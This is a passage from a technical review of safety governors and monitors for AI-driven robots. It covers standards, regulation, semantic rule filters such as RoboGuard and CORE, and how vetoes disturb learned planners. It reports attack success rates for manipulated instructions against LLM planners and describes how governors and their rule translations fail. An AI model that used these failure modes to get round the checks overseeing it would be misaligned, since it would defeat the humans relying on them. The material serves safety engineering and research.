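
ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the current ISO 10218-1, applies these grades to industrial robots. Hartmann and colleagues compare it with the 2011 edition.

| Subject | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Small, slow robots (Class I) | Level d | Level b |
| All other robots (Class II) | Level d | Level d |
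| Safety settings in software | No specific section | Verification, for example with checksums |
| Communication | No specific section | Protection against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages |
| Cybersecurity | Absent | Threat assessment, with protective measures where a threat could affect safety |

To count as Class I, a robot's arm must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The lower grade, level b, allows cheaper safety electronics than level d. But in a fleet of 500 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year, it allows up to ten dangerous failures a year, while level d allows up to one. The higher failure rate is easier to justify for a robot that cannot do much harm, though the limits on force and speed don't make a sharp tool harmless.

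A checksum is a short number calculated from all the safety settings. If somebody changes the size of a keep-clear zone, the checksum almost certainly changes too, so a technician can detect the change by comparing it with the one recorded at the last safety review. An attacker could replace both numbers, which is one reason the standard also calls for user authentication where the threat assessment shows it is needed.

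The new edition adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. A governor that calculates a protective separation distance depends on both. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years, and its main aim was to state functional safety requirements that the old edition only implied. Like ISO 10218-2, the new edition does not cover places open to the public.

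### A standard for governed aircraft

ISO 10218-1 sets requirements for individual safety functions, while ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes the whole arrangement in which a governor checks an untrusted planner. ASTM International first published F3269 for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021.

The standard calls the planner a "complex function", meaning software that engineers cannot verify by conventional means. It surrounds this function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts need evidence of reliability that matches the danger they guard against. The complex function can have weaker evidence, because the monitor can remove it from control. This is the Simplex architecture in the form of a certification method, and it has the same weakness. The recovery functions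 can't protect against a hazard that the monitor doesn't check for.

### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must use an outside assessment body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When such a system is built into a machine, only that system needs the outside assessment.

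That limit favours separate governors. A learned planner that performs no safety function appears to fall outside the obligation, even if it controls every movement. A governor with fixed, hand-written rules may count as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions". The manufacturer can assess such a unit itself if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. If the governor relies on a neural network to detect people, the outside assessment may become compulsory.

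It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving". Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests that a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek sells certification services, and its reading is not an official interpretation.

The regulation also makes several of a governor's conditions legal requirements. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.

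Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union law from July 2026, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers two separate assessments, but that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

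Some trade unionists object to the wait. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that could explain why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. However, the records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so the clause gives the driver no right to see them.

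### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA Halos for Robotics is a commercial platform that supplies many of the parts a governor needs. It runs on the IGX Thor computer, whose main processors handle the AI models. A separate "safety island" has its own power, clocks and connections. In one configuration, a hypervisor also keeps the safety software and the AI software in separate virtual machines. NVIDIA's announcement includes both technical claims and several kinds of outside review.

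| Part | NVIDIA's claim | Outside review that NVIDIA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety island | "SIL 3 capable" | No specific certificate named |
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards | Assessments by the testing companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland across its car and robot work |
| Automated trailer loading | Safe operation with fewer unnecessary stops | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept |
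| Agility's Digit humanoid | Faster development of safe humanoids | Inspection by NVIDIA's own laboratory, before final outside certification |

SIL 3 is a high safety integrity level. Engineers can use a "capable" part in a SIL 3 function, but the function meets SIL 3 only if the rest of the chain is also good enough. An inspection of a safety concept covers the design and comes before certification of a finished product. The robot version of Halos Core is available for early access, and the announcement doesn't mention any complete robot that has been certified with it.

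NVIDIA's laboratory is accredited as an inspection body. It checks whether customers have integrated the platform correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the customer then takes to an independent agency for final certification. The inspection may save work, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products it inspects, so the independent certificate is stronger evidence.

The trailer-loading example also shows the limits of isolating a governor. A driverless forklift may crawl or stop inside a trailer because its sensors can mistake the walls for obstacles. To avoid this, cameras on the building watch the loading area. If their software finds no workers there and the forklift is inside the trailer, a program on the safety island switches off the forklift's onboard protection. The program turns the protection back on when someone enters the area, or when another program detects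 a fault such as a blocked camera or poor lighting.

The safety island can keep that decision program running if the AI software crashes, but the program still relies on AI to find people. If the AI misses a worker in a picture that looks normal, the program will work as designed and leave the forklift's protection off.

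## Rules that depend on meaning

A kitchen robot asked for a knife could offer it to an adult handle first, to an adult blade first, or to a child. In all three cases the gripper may follow the same path at the same speed and stop at the same distance from the hand, so a governor that checks only distances and speeds would treat them alike. Enforcing a separation distance doesn't help, because the robot has to bring the knife within the person's reach to hand it over.

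Some rules that depend on meaning become geometric once somebody supplies the meaning. If the governor has data identifying the object as a knife and showing which end is the blade, "blade away from the person" is a limit on an angle. Handing a knife to a child is a harder case, because the danger depends on who receives it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety, which covers physical limits such as collisions and joint angles, from decision safety, which covers whether an action is appropriate in its context. One of its examples is putting a soft toy on a hot stove, which an arm can do without colliding with anything.

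A factory arm handles a short list of parts, so an engineer can write rules for each one. A robot driven by a language model or a vision-language-action model accepts requests in ordinary words and meets objects its designers never saw. If it can carry 100 kinds of object above, under or around 100 others, there are 30,000 combinations to judge. Most are harmless, but there are too many to check by hand.

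### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology made an early attempt to enforce rules of this kind on robot weapons. They designed an "ethical governor", a module between the weapon's controller and its actuators that checked every proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Arkin named it after the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

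The governor worked through these steps:

1. Turn sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. Fetch the active rules. Prohibitions from the laws of war are in a permanent store, and rules for the particular mission are in a temporary one.
3. If any prohibition applies, suppress the attack.
4. If no rule obliges the robot to attack, suppress the attack as well.
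5. Otherwise, estimate the harm to civilians and buildings. Suppress the attack if every available option would do more harm than the target's importance allows.

After suppressing an attack, the governor reported the reason to the planner and the operator. In one simulation, an aircraft's controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The third step stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

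The fourth step makes refusal the default. Most governors for robots instead allow any action that no rule forbids, so they let an action through if someone forgot to write the rule against it.

The main objections concern the inputs to the governor's logic. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on sensing nobody had yet developed. He argues that a computer would also need a definition of a civilian, which better cameras could not provide. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same classification problem. Arkin's team had acknowledged that accurate target recognition was a major assumption.

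Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is calculating which weapon would do the least damage, and the fifth step makes a similar calculation. The hard problem is judging whether a military advantage justifies any civilian deaths, which he would leave to a human commander who can be held accountable.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* rejects the comparison with a steam engine because it hides a clash of interests. An engine's owner wants the speed limited, whereas a weapon's operator may want to do what the governor forbids. The paper also warns that engineers could end up settling moral questions out of public view.

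A kitchen robot avoids some of these problems because its owner rarely wants anybody hurt and refusing a doubtful request usually does little harm. Researchers have since applied the idea in milder settings. A 2017 version monitored interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of risk with written rules for a robot arm. The classification problem remains, since a robot can't apply a rule about children unless it can recognise a child.

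### A slow check on meaning, a fast check on motion

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can now supply some of the common sense that Sharkey found missing, but they are slow. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a governor for robots that move around unfamiliar buildings. The most accurate model tested took 4.1 seconds on average to interpret a picture, while the robot needed a new command every tenth of a second. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 4.9 metres in that time.

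The model therefore can't approve each command. In CORE it writes rules, and a fast filter enforces them until the model answers again. The model might name the area "around the wet floor sign" or "between the traffic cones" as unsafe. Other software finds the sign or the cones in the picture and marks the area on a map of the floor. A barrier condition then keeps the robot out of that area.

In 30 simulated runs, the planner directed the robot toward a place it should not go. CORE prevented the violation in 28 of them. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none, and one with rules that a language model had written before seeing the building prevented five.

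Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use the same division of labour for an arm. Their software asks a language model about the held object and each object in the scene, and each kind of answer changes a different part of the governor. For a cup of water near a laptop, the translation looks like this:

| The model's answer | What the governor does with it |
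|---|---|
| Do not move the cup above the laptop | Extends the laptop's measured shape upwards, beyond the arm's reach, and keeps the gripper out of that column |
| Be cautious near the laptop | Lets the gripper approach the column's edge only at a reduced speed |
| Do not rotate the cup | Adds a penalty for tilting or turning the gripper |

None of these restrictions applies when the gripper holds a dry sponge. Brunke and colleagues had a person steer the arm by remote control and measured how much of the time the arm broke a rule.

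| Held object and scene | No governor | Distances and joint limits only | Rules about meaning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The middle column shows that collision avoidance does little to keep a candle out from under a balloon. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence, because they show only that the filter enforced the list of rules the language model had generated, not whether that list was right.

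### RoboGuard: checking a plan

The knife can also be stopped earlier, before the arm moves at all, by checking the plan. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a governor for robots whose planner is a language model. The planner in their tests ran on GPT-4o and issued commands such as "go to this region" or "inspect this object". RoboGuard checks a plan as follows:

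1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot explores, its mapping software records regions, the objects in them and the routes between them.
3. A second language model applies each general rule to the current map, reasoning step by step. It does not receive the user's instruction, so the wording of a request can't influence it directly.
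4. This model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for which events may happen and in what order.
5. Software converts the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states with a transition for each action, and follows the plan through it.
6. If the plan ends in an accepted state, the robot may carry it out. If it does not, the safety rules take the plan's place.

For example, G(¬goto(region_1)) means that the robot must never go to region 1. G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". A rule against blocking a doorway needs an order of events, and a formula such as

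G(goto(door) → F(¬goto(door)))

requires a robot that goes to the doorway to do something else eventually, where F stands for "at some later point". The formula sets no deadline, so it can't tell a robot that pauses in the doorway for a second from one that stands there for ten minutes.

RoboGuard's rules change with the map. In one trial, the planner was asked to find a person and drive into them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a rule that kept the robot from driving towards them.

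Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit, in ten wordings each and in three kinds of simulated environment. The planner alone refused almost all plainly worded requests. When instructions were manipulated, unsafe plans got through in 92.3% of runs without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, rising to 5.2% in the hardest version of the test. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful plans that the planner had accepted. With 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

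These figures are good evidence of resistance to deliberate misuse. They are weaker evidence of protection against honest mistakes, such as handing someone a knife blade first. Nobody requests that, and the commands "go to" and "inspect" could not express it.

The written reasoning in step 3 reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 12.8% to 4.3% in a separate test in the simulated office building.

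A plan can also become unsafe after it passes the check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* classifies RoboGuard as a filter applied to plans before execution, and argues for monitoring throughout the task. When conditions changed partway through in its simulations, robots continued unsafely in every case without monitoring and in 22.2% of cases with it.

### Contextual Safety Filtering: checking a motion

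Kicking a ball and kicking a person take nearly the same movement. *CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Contextual Safety Filtering, which makes the limits on a humanoid's motion depend on who or what is in the scene. The planner is a motion generator, a neural network that turns a sentence such as "throw a forward punch" into a whole-body movement. A separate controller then makes the robot follow it.

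Each rule names an unsafe behaviour and whoever it endangers. Of the six rules used in the tests, four were about violence towards people, one was about children and one was about animals. A rule becomes active if the command resembles the unsafe behaviour more than a harmless one, or if the camera software reports something that matches the protected person or animal. The command "Punch the wall" therefore activates a rule if somebody is standing there.

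The governor then needs a limit that it can calculate. To get one, it has the generator produce two reference motions, one from the description of the unsafe behaviour and one from a harmless version of the command. Software stores each motion as a long list of numbers. With s for the safe reference, w for the unsafe one and y for the motion under construction, the margin is

m(y) = −(y − s)·(w − s)/‖w − s‖.

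The margin m(y) is zero at the safe reference and falls as the motion shifts in the direction of the unsafe reference. An active rule requires m(y) ≥ 0.

Suppose two numbers could describe a motion, how far the fist drives forward and how far the body turns. Let the safe reference be (0, 0), the unsafe one (4, 0) and the proposed motion (3, 2). The margin is −(3 × 4 + 2 × 0)/4 = −3, so the motion breaks the rule. The nearest motion that satisfies the rule is (0, 2), which removes the punch and leaves the turn.

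This corrects the shape of a movement in the same way that a barrier governor corrects a speed. Its advantage over rules about distance is that at least one motion always satisfies all the active rules, because they share the same safe reference, where every margin is zero.

In some generators, the safe and unsafe references are hard to tell apart, and the smallest correction does too little. For these generators, Yang and colleagues first pull the motion partway towards the safe reference, then apply the correction. In the example, pulling it halfway gives (1.5, 1), and the correction changes this to (0, 1), so the robot also loses half of its harmless turn.

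Yang and colleagues applied the filter to four generators without retraining them. In 2,688 clips, half of them filtered, they counted bursts of fast movement with an outstretched hand or foot. Filtering cut the rate of these bursts to a tenth of the unfiltered rate on three generators and a fifth on the fourth. The correct rule became active in every unsafe case. However, the test supplied the list of people and objects in the scene, so it did not measure how often a camera would miss someone.

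Between 88% and 100% of harmless motions counted as preserved, but this count is generous because it includes motions that moved closer to their safe reference. On a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (the robot only stands still), the average change to harmless motions ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 depending on the generator. The danger count includes only fast movements, so a robot that slowly held out a knife blade first would score as safe.

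Given the same command, a real Unitree G1 humanoid punched when only an object was in front of it and switched to a safe motion when a person was there. In another trial, a person came into view after the robot had begun to strike an object, and the robot broke off the strike. The governor had checked the rest of the motion against the newly active rule and replaced it with a safe continuation, blended in so that the controller could follow it.

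Yang and colleagues do not report how many hardware trials they ran. They also do not report how long the robot took to break off a strike, which matters because a punch lasts only a fraction of a second. The calculation takes only 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per call, so most of the delay probably comes from recognising the person and stopping the limb. The filter leaves the robot's path across the floor to the generator, so a robot that has broken off a kick may keep walking towards the person, and an ordinary separation rule still has to stop it.

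### When the translation is wrong

RoboGuard comes with a proof that any plan it passes obeys the formulas. But a language model writes the formulas, so, as Ravichandran and colleagues point out, safety depends on how well the formulas match what the designer meant. Some of their tests required the model to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. If it doesn't, no formula mentions the hammer, and a plan to fetch one for an attacker passes the check even though the logic is correct.

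Contextual Safety Filtering has a similar weakness in its reference motions. Its proof guarantees the margin, but the two reference motions are only examples of what a rule means. If the generated example of hitting a child looks different from the motion the robot is about to make, the margin may be positive even though the robot's motion is dangerous.

Brunke and colleagues measured the quality of translation directly, on a set of more than 50 correct rules. Their language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. If a cluttered kitchen needs 20 rules, and each has an independent 99% chance of being on the list, the list will be complete about 82% of the time. It would also contain about 13 unnecessary rules, each of which may send the arm on a detour. Lists for new kitchens could well be worse, since Brunke and colleagues adjusted the wording of their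 questions until the results on a validation set were good enough.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on a real four-legged Spot robot, which behaved correctly in 26 of 30 runs. They traced the four failures, and three more in simulation, to the model misjudging the scene or the software putting the rule in the wrong place. The filter that enforced the rules caused none of them. In two of the simulated runs, the model identified the danger too late.

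A robot can also follow a rule and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can obey a rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher throughout the move and still drag the pitcher off the table by the cord.

Designers can limit the damage in several ways. Brunke and colleagues ask the model each question several times and take the majority answer, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. A person can also read the translated rules before the robot uses them, which is realistic in a warehouse but much less so in a home where the scene changes every hour. This isn't possible when a network takes the sentence itself as input alongside the camera images, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), because there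 are no translated rules to read.

The most useful precaution is probably to let translated rules add restrictions but never loosen the fixed limits on distance, speed and force. If the language model misreads a rule, the robot may then be slower or less helpful, but those limits still apply. A misreading could also leave out a rule that the fixed limits don't cover, such as the one about the child. For a few serious hazards, a simpler rule may be better. A robot that always puts knives down on the counter instead of handing them to anyone has to recognise a knife, but doesn't have to judge who is old enough to take it.

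## How vetoes disturb a learned planner

A learned planner usually copies demonstrations in which nothing interrupted the robot. When a governor corrects an action, the robot can end up in a position that no demonstration covers. The planner has little basis for choosing a good action there, so its next proposal may be useless or unsafe. The governor then intervenes again and may push the robot further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift.

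### The loop on a reaching task

Suppose a vision-language-action model has learned to move a robot arm to a sponge by copying a person who steered it there 200 times along nearly the same path. Someone then puts a box in that path.

1. The model proposes to move straight ahead, because no demonstration included a detour.
2. A barrier governor removes the part of the motion that points into the box, and the gripper slides sideways along the edge.
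3. The cameras now view the sponge from an unfamiliar angle. The model may steer back towards the line, and so into the box, or close the gripper too early.
4. The governor corrects any unsafe proposal, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a real arm. They trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on 200 ordinary demonstrations of putting a sponge into a basket, then put an obstacle in the usual path in every run. Without a governor, the arm finished the task in 6 of 20 runs but hit the obstacle in all of them. With a barrier governor, it never hit the obstacle but finished only once.

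The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. GR00T N1.5, another vision-language-action model, finished the sponge task 7 times without the governor and 8 times with it. On the drawer-closing task, its successes fell from 14 without the governor to 8 with it.

### Braking on the intended path

One remedy is to let the governor change the robot's speed but not its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed such a path-consistent filter for diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random noise. These policies produce actions in chunks. On the real arm, each chunk contained 16 actions, and the arm carried out six of them, over 0.2 seconds, before the policy generated a new chunk. The filter works as follows:

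1. Add up the joint movements in the chunk to get a series of waypoints.
2. Calculate the fastest smooth trajectory through the waypoints that the arm's limits allow.
3. Follow this trajectory under SARA shield's check, which always keeps a verified stop along the same path ready.

SARA shield runs its check up to 1,000 times a second. Earlier versions accepted only one goal at a time and planned for the robot to stop there, which works poorly with a policy that produces many small actions. In simulation, planning through the whole chunk of actions raised average task success from 44% to 72% when the governor allowed gentle contact.

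Slowing the arm must not give the policy unfamiliar inputs either. If the inputs included joint speeds, an arm stopped halfway through a reach would produce readings unlike any in the demonstrations. On the real arm, the policy therefore received only camera images and joint angles.

| Task | No braking | Barrier governor | Path-consistent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks, average | 70% | 4% | 69% |
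| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 43% | 80% |
| Taking blocks from a person's hand | 100% | – | 97% |
| Bringing a fork to a printed face | 63% | – | 63% |

The table gives the share of runs in which the robot finished its task. On the real arm, every run without the filter broke a safety rule at some point, and no run with it did. Each real-world figure comes from 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 24 and 13 successes in the sorting task is unlikely to be due to chance. The recorded paths also support the explanation, since the barrier governor often pushed the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations covered, and the policy had difficulty returning.

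The filter works well in these tasks because people move their hands away. The arm would wait indefinitely in front of a stationary box, so Römer and colleagues describe their method as one for moving obstacles.

### Demonstrations that cover the detours

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach. They let the governor push the arm aside and prepare the model for the places where it may end up. For each task they started with 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 150 of one kind:

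- **Ordinary:** obstacles are present but not in the way, and the demonstrator takes the direct path.
- **Varied:** there are no obstacles, but the demonstrator follows curved paths or keeps to the left or right.
- **Avoidance:** an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator goes over it or round either side.

The total is always 200, so any improvement comes from variety, not extra data. The table shows how often the arm finished without a collision with the governor on, out of 20 runs each.

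| Task and model | Ordinary | Varied | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0% to 90%, is measured against models without a governor, which collided every time. The "Ordinary" column is the fairer baseline, and the improvement over it is still large.

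Huang and colleagues also prove a condition under which new demonstrations help. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution the robot meets when the governor is on. TV measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. If new demonstrations make up a share β of the data, the distance between the training data and p_S is at most

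(1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S).

With 150 new demonstrations out of 200, β is 0.75. If the old demonstrations were 1.6 from p_S and the new ones 1.0, the combined data would be at most 1.15 from p_S. New demonstrations improve coverage whenever they are closer to governed operation than the old ones. But nobody knows p_S when collecting the data, and better coverage does not guarantee that the robot finishes its task, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

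With only 50 extra demonstrations, π0.5 finished the sponge task safely in 50% of runs after varied training and 60% after avoidance training. Avoidance training on one task also improved safety on another. After 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary demonstrations alone.

A planner trained on the demonstrations still needs the governor. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the share of collision-free runs fell from 100% to 80% for varied training and 65% for avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively.

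### Training with the governor switched on

A policy that learns by trial and error can train with the governor active. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. The governor, which the paper calls a shield, can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the policy should learn about the action it originally proposed.

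Suppose a robot has to stop in front of a shelf. The policy proposes full speed, the governor brakes, and the robot stops in the right place and earns its reward. If that reward counts towards the original proposal, the policy learns that full speed is a good way to stop at shelves. This causes no trouble while the governor is there. A penalty for each correction encourages the policy to brake by itself, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may still remain in the finished policy. They conclude that the governor has to stay with or without the penalty.

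Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what happens when it doesn't. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. In each step, the training program subtracted

α‖u′ − u‖²

from the reward, where ‖u′ − u‖ is the size of the correction and α the weight of the penalty. The highest possible score was 250.

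| Training | Score with the governor | Score after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No governor, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Governor, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Governor, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Governor, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Governor, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy could not fly without the governor. With a large penalty, it kept its average score when the governor was removed, but every version then broke the limits at times. The policy in the first row scored higher without the governor because it could then fly outside the permitted space.

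Training with the governor improved the final score only slightly. A policy trained without it, but with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits, scored 210 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the governor after training. However, that policy had broken the limits in 67% of its training steps, compared with about 0.2% for policies trained with the governor. This difference matters a great deal if the policy trains on a real drone.

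*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a governor need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect governor, which passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available to the learner. The robot must also use the same governor after training. Real governors block some safe actions too, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting loss of performance.

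In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a field. Policies that trained with a governor won 76.5% of their games. Adding the governor to other policies only after training raised their share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, three of the four policies won less often with the governor, and the win rate of one fell from 68% to 46%. These policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the governor kept interrupting them.

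The governor in that study was itself a trained network, and even the policies that trained with it broke a safety rule in 10% of their games.

### Removing or changing the governor

Some researchers want to remove the governor after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that a shield may be discarded once the policy has learned the best behaviour, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid with both a barrier governor and a reward for safe proposals, then let it avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the governor. Removing the governor saves computation on the robot and avoids corrections based on noisy sensor readings. But nothing then checks the robot's actions in a situation that training did not prepare it for, and the drone's limit violations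 are a reason for caution.

A governor can also become outdated while running. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier based on the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the robot's mass, v its speed and F its braking force. A 50-kilogram robot with 100 newtons of braking force needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If a new arm raises its mass to 75 kilograms, it needs 1.5 metres, and a governor still using the old mass will let it get too close to obstacles.

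Updating the mass makes the governor safe again but may disrupt the policy, which learned to rely on the shorter stopping distance. The governor will now interrupt approaches it used to allow. Stolz and colleagues therefore update the governor first, then measure how often the robot reaches its goal and how often the governor intervenes. If the results don't meet set thresholds, engineers fine-tune the policy with the new governor, retrain it from scratch or redesign it.

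### Repeating a plan, oscillating and freezing

Vetoes can also leave conventional planners stuck, even though these planners have no training data to stray from. A route planner given the same map and goal will normally produce the same route. If the governor has detected a pallet blocking the route that is missing from the planner's map, it will veto that route every time. Such disagreements are more likely when the governor has its own sensors, because the planner may lack the data that led to the veto.

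A planner that reacts to a veto but doesn't store it can oscillate. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away through the left aisle and 13 metres away through the right one. After 2 metres in the left aisle, the governor stops the robot. The planner sends it back towards the right aisle, but at the next update the left route looks shorter again, at 8 metres against 15. The robot turns round and the governor stops it again. To prevent this, the planner has to keep the left aisle marked as blocked until a sensor shows it is clear.

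In a crowd, the robot may freeze because the planner proposes only one speed. When a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the warehouse robot needs 2.55 metres of separation to travel at 1.2 metres per second, but only about 1 metre to travel at 0.3 metres per second. If the planner always proposes the higher speed, the robot will stand still whenever somebody is within 2.55 metres, even when it could safely creep forward. If people are closer than 0.6 metres, no forward speed passes the governor's check, and the robot has to wait or ask them to make room.

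### What the governor should report back

A bare refusal leaves the planner guessing. If the nearest person is 1.1 metres away, the warehouse robot's speed limit is about 0.36 metres per second. A planner that starts at 1.2 and tries 0.1 less each time would collect nine vetoes before a proposal passed. If the governor reported the limit, the second proposal could pass. A useful report would contain the following:

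| Content | Example | What the planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint | Separation from a person | Slow down or wait, instead of looking for a fault |
| Where the plan breaks it | 2 metres into the left aisle | Mark that part of the map as blocked |
| The action carried out | Braked to a halt | Plan from the robot's actual state |
| An allowed alternative | Up to 0.36 metres per second | Propose something that will pass |
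| How long the report holds | Until the next scan | Try again when the person has gone |

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield gives the policy either a list of safe actions or the action it carried out. They also let the policy submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a small simulated world with a moving opponent, only a policy that submitted three choices and was not penalized for vetoed ones found the shortest route. Policies that submitted a single choice learned a longer one.

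When the governor reports to the planner also matters. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most shields of this kind interrupt only when an unsafe action is imminent, which can force the robot into safe but poor behaviour. A governor that looks further ahead could warn the planner while a small detour is still possible. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone tests, a governor that considered the policy's next two actions instead of one caused less chatter.

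A planner also needs a way to use the report. A route planner can mark an aisle as blocked, and a language model can read a sentence about the broken rule. A diffusion policy trained only on images and joint angles has no input for either. Römer and colleagues note that replanning around a constraint would require a policy trained with descriptions of constraints as an input. Without one, a separate program has to count the vetoes and call a person when the same veto keeps happening.

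## A separate governor or safety inside the planner

If a planner satisfied every constraint, a governor would have nothing to veto and the robot would lose no time to interventions. Engineers can build constraints into a planner in two main ways, and either can replace a separate governor or work alongside one.

A planner that chooses its motion by optimisation can treat a rule, such as a separation distance, as a condition that every candidate motion must satisfy. Some learned policies allow something similar. For example, π0.5 generates movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a motion. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies constraints during that process.

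The alternative is to train the policy to avoid harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the formulation used by SafeVLA, a well-known method of this kind. The policy π learns to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

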